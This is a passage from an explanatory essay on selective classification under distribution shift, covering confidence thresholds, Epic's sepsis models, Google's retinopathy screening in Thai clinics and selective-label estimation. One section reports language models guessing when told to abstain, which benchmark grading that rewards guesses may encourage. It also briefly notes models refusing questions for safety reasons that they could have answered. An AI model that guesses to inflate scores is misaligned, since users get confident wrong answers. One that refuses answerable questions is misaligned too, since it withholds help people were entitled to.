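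The satellite and video results differ because the relation between confidence and accuracy largely held with fewer video frames but broke down under heavy cloud. If a shift makes low confidence more common but leaves the accuracy at each confidence level unchanged, a threshold rejects more inputs, and if the confidences are calibrated, the selective risk cannot exceed 1 minus the threshold. This is roughly what happened with fewer frames. Under heavy cloud, accuracy fell sharply even among confident predictions, so a threshold chosen on clean images could not keep the selective risk low.

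Mild shifts are more likely to leave the relation intact. When Ortiz compressed the video frames heavily instead of removing them, the error rate at 70% coverage rose only from 9.4% to 10.8%. With slight motion blur, the area below the ideal curve for satellite images was 0.045, close to the 0.038 for clean images. But a shift that looks mild to a person may not be mild for a classifier, and an engineer without target labels cannot check accuracy at each confidence level.

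### Language models that answer anyway

Ortiz's prompt also told the model to abstain if the frames did not show enough to answer. Of the 297 replies the system could read in the first experiment, at most one left the answer blank, while about 70 of the other 296 were wrong. The model's stated confidence still partly separated right answers from wrong ones. The 105 answers with a confidence below 0.71 were wrong about half the time, and rejecting them removed about three-quarters of all errors.

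One explanation is how developers grade language models. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions with five options each, and both know the answers to the same 700. The first guesses on the other 300, gets about 60 right, and scores about 760. The second abstains on those 300 and scores 700. The benchmark ranks the first model higher, although it gives about 240 wrong answers and the second gives none.

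If each wrong answer loses k points, an answer that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − k(1 − p), which is positive only if p > k/(1 + k). The grader can set k = t/(1 − t) to make answering worthwhile only when p > t, which is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1 − t. For t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points, and the two models score 40 and 700.

One possible reply is that the right deduction depends on the use, since a wrong answer does more harm in medicine than in a quiz, and a single benchmark can't represent every use. Stating the deduction in each question would address this, but a model would then have to adjust its answers to the stated value. The argument also assumes that developers train or choose models to do well on such benchmarks. Ortiz's experiment is consistent with the argument but doesn't test it, because nobody compared models trained under different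 grading schemes.

Prompts alone do not seem to solve the problem. Ortiz cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that models handling both images and text tend to answer instead of admitting uncertainty. Different prompts improved the models' assessment of their own answers but did not remove the miscalibration. Counting refusals can also mislead, because a model may refuse a question for safety reasons when it could have answered correctly.

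Better grading also cannot add information that a model's confidence lacks. Rabanser and Papernot measured this information in two sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open model family, using the probability of the first answer token as the confidence. They used two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (many academic subjects). The last two columns correct for accuracy in the same way as before.

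| Model and test | Accuracy | Area below the ideal curve | Area for a random ordering | Measured area as a share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| 12 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| 4 billion parameters, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| 12 billion parameters, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

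Rabanser and Papernot conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap, and the area was smaller for the larger model on both tests. But this was because the larger model had fewer wrong answers to reject. After the correction for accuracy, it ordered its answers no better than the smaller one. Both models are small and much weaker than the strongest systems of 2026, so these figures don't show how well current models detect their own errors.

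On the quarter of MMLU questions that Rabanser and Papernot classed as noisiest, the smaller model's area was 0.316. A random ordering leaves an area of at most 0.368 at any accuracy, so the model's confidence was only slightly better than chance at picking out its errors there. They attribute the result to irreducible noise in the answers, meaning variation that the question does not determine and no model can predict. However, they sorted the questions partly by how well language models agreed with people, which would also select questions that are merely hard for the models and that a stronger model could answer correctly.

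## What records of deployed classifiers show

Researchers choose the shift on a benchmark and have a label for every test input, whereas in a hospital nobody chooses the shift, and a patient may have a label only because a doctor ordered a test. If a classifier does worse there than its developer claimed, the patients or η(x) may be different, or the developer may have built the classifier badly. Most records don't contain enough information to distinguish these causes.

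### A sepsis model and its replacement

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a logistic regression model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores give 0.5.

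*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations, of which 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis.

If missed cases and false alerts count equally, the model's error rate is about 20%, compared with 6.6% for a rule that never raises an alert. The model does better than that rule only if missing a case is more than about seven times as bad as a false alert. Weighting missed cases that heavily seems reasonable for a deadly condition, but it assumes that the alert gives doctors new information. Only 183 of the patients the model correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics, or about one such patient for every 38 alerts.

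Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the way Epic developed the model. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such labels learns to predict the cases that doctors recognise. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded any scores the model gave after the clinician had acted.

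The label had therefore changed as well as the patients, and η depends on the label. Singh says Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. The two AUCs alone can't show how much of the drop came from the definition and how much from the patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other external validations of the same model.

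Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as locally trained on a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

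| Health system | Cases that began in the emergency department | AUC | Threshold | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | Share caught if those count as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% | 48% |

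This time the developer's claim held up. But a threshold does not transfer between sites, since Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer cases in Michigan than the threshold of 14 chosen there. The AUC was higher where more cases began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it develops during a hospital stay. If so, the difference in AUC is partly due to a difference in inputs.

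They could not test that explanation separately. Each site had tuned the model on its own past patients, so the results do not compare a single classifier across four populations. The label may also mean different things at different sites, because it requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. Where doctors treat more readily, η can be higher for identical patients.

The original model ran silently on the same encounters, which makes it the most informative comparison. Its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version did better at every site and every threshold. Because the patients and labels were the same, the original model must have made errors that a better model could avoid. However, only the new version's alerts reached doctors, and an alert might have led a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then produced the label. The rate of sepsis did not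 change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

The last two columns of the table cover patients for whom the model gave no usable score. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores are too variable. The study therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If we count them as missed, the model caught between 42% and 54% of all sepsis cases instead of 60%.

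An experiment can separate the causes of a drop in accuracy better than a hospital record can. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study in which chatbots identified the medical condition with 95% accuracy in the laboratory, but with less than 35% accuracy when volunteers described the scenarios to them. The right answers stayed the same, so the change in inputs must explain the drop. The lowest possible error may also have risen, because a volunteer can leave out a decisive symptom.

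### Refusing photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and getting a specialist's reading of a retinal photograph could take up to ten weeks. Google developed a system that gives a result in under ten minutes, with a claimed accuracy above 90%. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used it (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).

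The developers had trained the system on high-quality scans and designed it to refuse photographs below a quality threshold. Nurses in the clinics photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system refused more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. The clinics told patients whose images were refused to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when they believed a refused image showed a healthy eye.

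The share of patients with a refused image can be larger than the share of images refused. If the system refuses one image in five and each patient needs one image of each eye, 20% of patients have a refused image if both of a patient's images are always refused together, and 36% if refusals are independent. Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million people. Referring a fifth of them would mean 540,000 appointments a year, or 2,700 for each retinal specialist.

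A quality threshold is a rough substitute for Chow's rule. A leaking blood vessel can be obvious even in a poor photograph, and the developers' threshold did not reflect the burden of the extra journey. The research team later reduced that burden without changing the classifier. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began reviewing the refused images alongside the patient's medical records, instead of patients being referred automatically.

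Refusal rates also depend heavily on how the photographs are taken. *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022) reports that staff judged only about 3.5% of images ungradable in a Spanish hospital programme with trained nurses and a fixed camera. Because people made that judgement, the figure is not directly comparable with the Thai one. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a report that using handheld cameras without dilating the pupils lowers the share of gradable images by about 20%.

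### Screening with people as a backup

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The deep learning system gave its results immediately, and a retina specialist also read every image as a safeguard. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy. It detected 91.4% of cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and both correctly ruled out the condition in about 95% of the patients without it.

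Here too, accuracy in use was no lower than claimed. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, but this includes people with disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images, so we can't tell from this figure how often the system refused. The comparison also covers the system and the specialists separately, so it doesn't show how accurate the specialists would be on only the cases the system passed to them, which might be harder than average.

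Google has also tested a system that reads mammograms. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes its deployment at 12 screening sites in London. The deployment included automated checks of whether each case was eligible, and the researchers monitored the inputs for distribution shift and adjusted the system's threshold during the study. The results did not affect patients' care, so the deployment could test the checks and the threshold but not the effect of passing difficult cases to radiologists.

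*AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* summarises two studies of Google's mammography models. In both, the system caught more cancers than the first human reader, with statistically equivalent specificity. In one study, the researchers determined who had cancer by following up after three months. If the system flagged a cancer that the radiologists missed, and no doctor found it within those three months, the study would count a correct warning as a false alarm.

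### Failures that leave no record

None of these studies could measure how far a classifier was from the best possible one, because nobody knows the lowest possible error for sepsis or retinopathy. Wong and colleagues note that other sepsis models have had higher reported AUCs than Epic's second version, but those results come from other hospitals and perhaps from easier cases.

Published evaluations are also a selective sample. According to Epic, by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them locally, so they have no results to publish. Developers have a reason to publish good results, but researchers may find a well-known product's failure more interesting to report, so it is hard to know whether the published cases are better or worse than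 average.

Even a published evaluation can lack the outcomes needed to judge whether a system's refusals were worthwhile. The Spanish evaluation excluded all ungradable images, which removed 81 of its 3,270 patients from the data. Suppose a system answers on 80% of inputs and 5% of those answers are wrong. Without the correct labels for the other 20%, we can only say that its error rate would be between 4% and 24% if it answered every input.

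In the sepsis study, a patient with sepsis who never received a culture and antibiotics counted as not having sepsis. This is worse than a missing outcome, because the record contains a wrong label.

### Estimating performance with selective labels

Labels are called selective when earlier decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. A bank, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. The observed η can then differ from the true one even if the population has not changed, and an analyst could mistake the difference for concept shift.

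Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate a classifier's average loss on a target population when selective labels and covariate shift occur together. The evaluator has source inputs, outcomes for some of them, and target inputs without outcomes. Let π(x) be the probability that a source case with input x has a recorded outcome. The method makes four assumptions:

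- Among source cases with the same x, whether the outcome is on record does not depend on the outcome itself.
- η(x) is the same in the source and the target.
- π(x) stays above some positive constant.
- The density ratio w(x) has a finite upper limit.

Let L be the loss on a case, D equal 1 if its outcome is on record and 0 otherwise, and μ(x) be the average loss at x among the recorded source cases. Then

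(average loss on the target) = E_T[μ(X)] = E_S[ w(X) · D · L / π(X) ]

The first expression estimates the loss at each input and averages it over the target. The second reweights the recorded cases, so that a case with a 10% chance of being on record stands for ten. Ulichney and Coston combine the two. With hats for estimated functions and n_S for the number of source cases, recorded or not, their estimator is equivalent to

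(average of μ̂(x) over the target inputs) + (1/n_S) Σ [ŵ(x)/π̂(x)] · (L − μ̂(x))

where the sum covers the recorded source cases. It corrects μ̂ by the amount it gets wrong on cases with known outcomes. If μ̂ is exact, the corrections average to zero even with the wrong weights. If the weights are exact, the corrections remove any error in μ̂. When both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. For example, if μ̂ is too high by 0.1 everywhere and the weights are 10% too large, the bias is only 0.01. To keep the estimates from fitting the same noise twice, the method estimates the functions on one part of the data and applies the formula to another.

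In the three-region example, suppose outcomes are recorded for 90% of source cases in region A, 50% in B and 10% in C. A classifier that always predicts 1 then has an error rate of 6.9% on the recorded cases. Correcting only for the missing outcomes gives 9.0%, the true error on the source. Weighting the recorded cases only for the shift towards region C gives about 16%, and correcting for both gives about 49%, the true error on the target.

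The corrected figure has a standard error of about five percentage points because it depends mostly on recorded cases from region C, and a source sample of 10,000 has about ten of these.

The first assumption matters even more. Suppose doctors notice something that the data omit, and test half of the patients in region C whose true label is 1 but only about 6% of the rest. They still test 10% of the region's patients, but half of the recorded labels there are 1, although the true share is 10%. The method would then estimate a target error of about 29% instead of 49%, and more data of the same kind would not correct the error in this estimate.

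Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions. They first used real patient characteristics with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true loss. They trained a classifier at one hospital, left out outcomes more often for older patients, and estimated the classifier's performance at three hospitals with different patients. Their estimator had the least bias at all three. Its typical total error was among the lowest, although at two of the hospitals a method that corrected for only one problem did about as well.

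They then used real outcomes from four laboratory tests, which are recorded only if a doctor ordered the test. For BNP, a marker of heart strain, the estimated loss at two of the hospitals was significantly higher than the uncorrected loss at the source. The same was true for low blood oxygen at one hospital. Estimates for the other two tests, which detect muscle and heart damage, changed less between hospitals.

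Nobody knows the true loss in these cases, so the results show that the corrections matter but not that they are right. The first assumption is also doubtful here, because a doctor may order a heart test for chest pain, which the classifier's inputs did not include. Those inputs were demographic details, admission characteristics and the type of intensive-care unit. In further simulations, hidden influences on testing and a change in η each biased every method.

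Refusals are a more basic problem for this approach. If a system refuses every image below a fixed quality threshold and nobody records what those patients turn out to have, π(x) is zero for those images and the third assumption fails. No weighting can replace the missing outcomes. A clinic could solve this by giving a random share of the refused patients a full eye examination. Random selection would make the first assumption true for them by design, and examining even one in ten would raise π(x) to 0.1.
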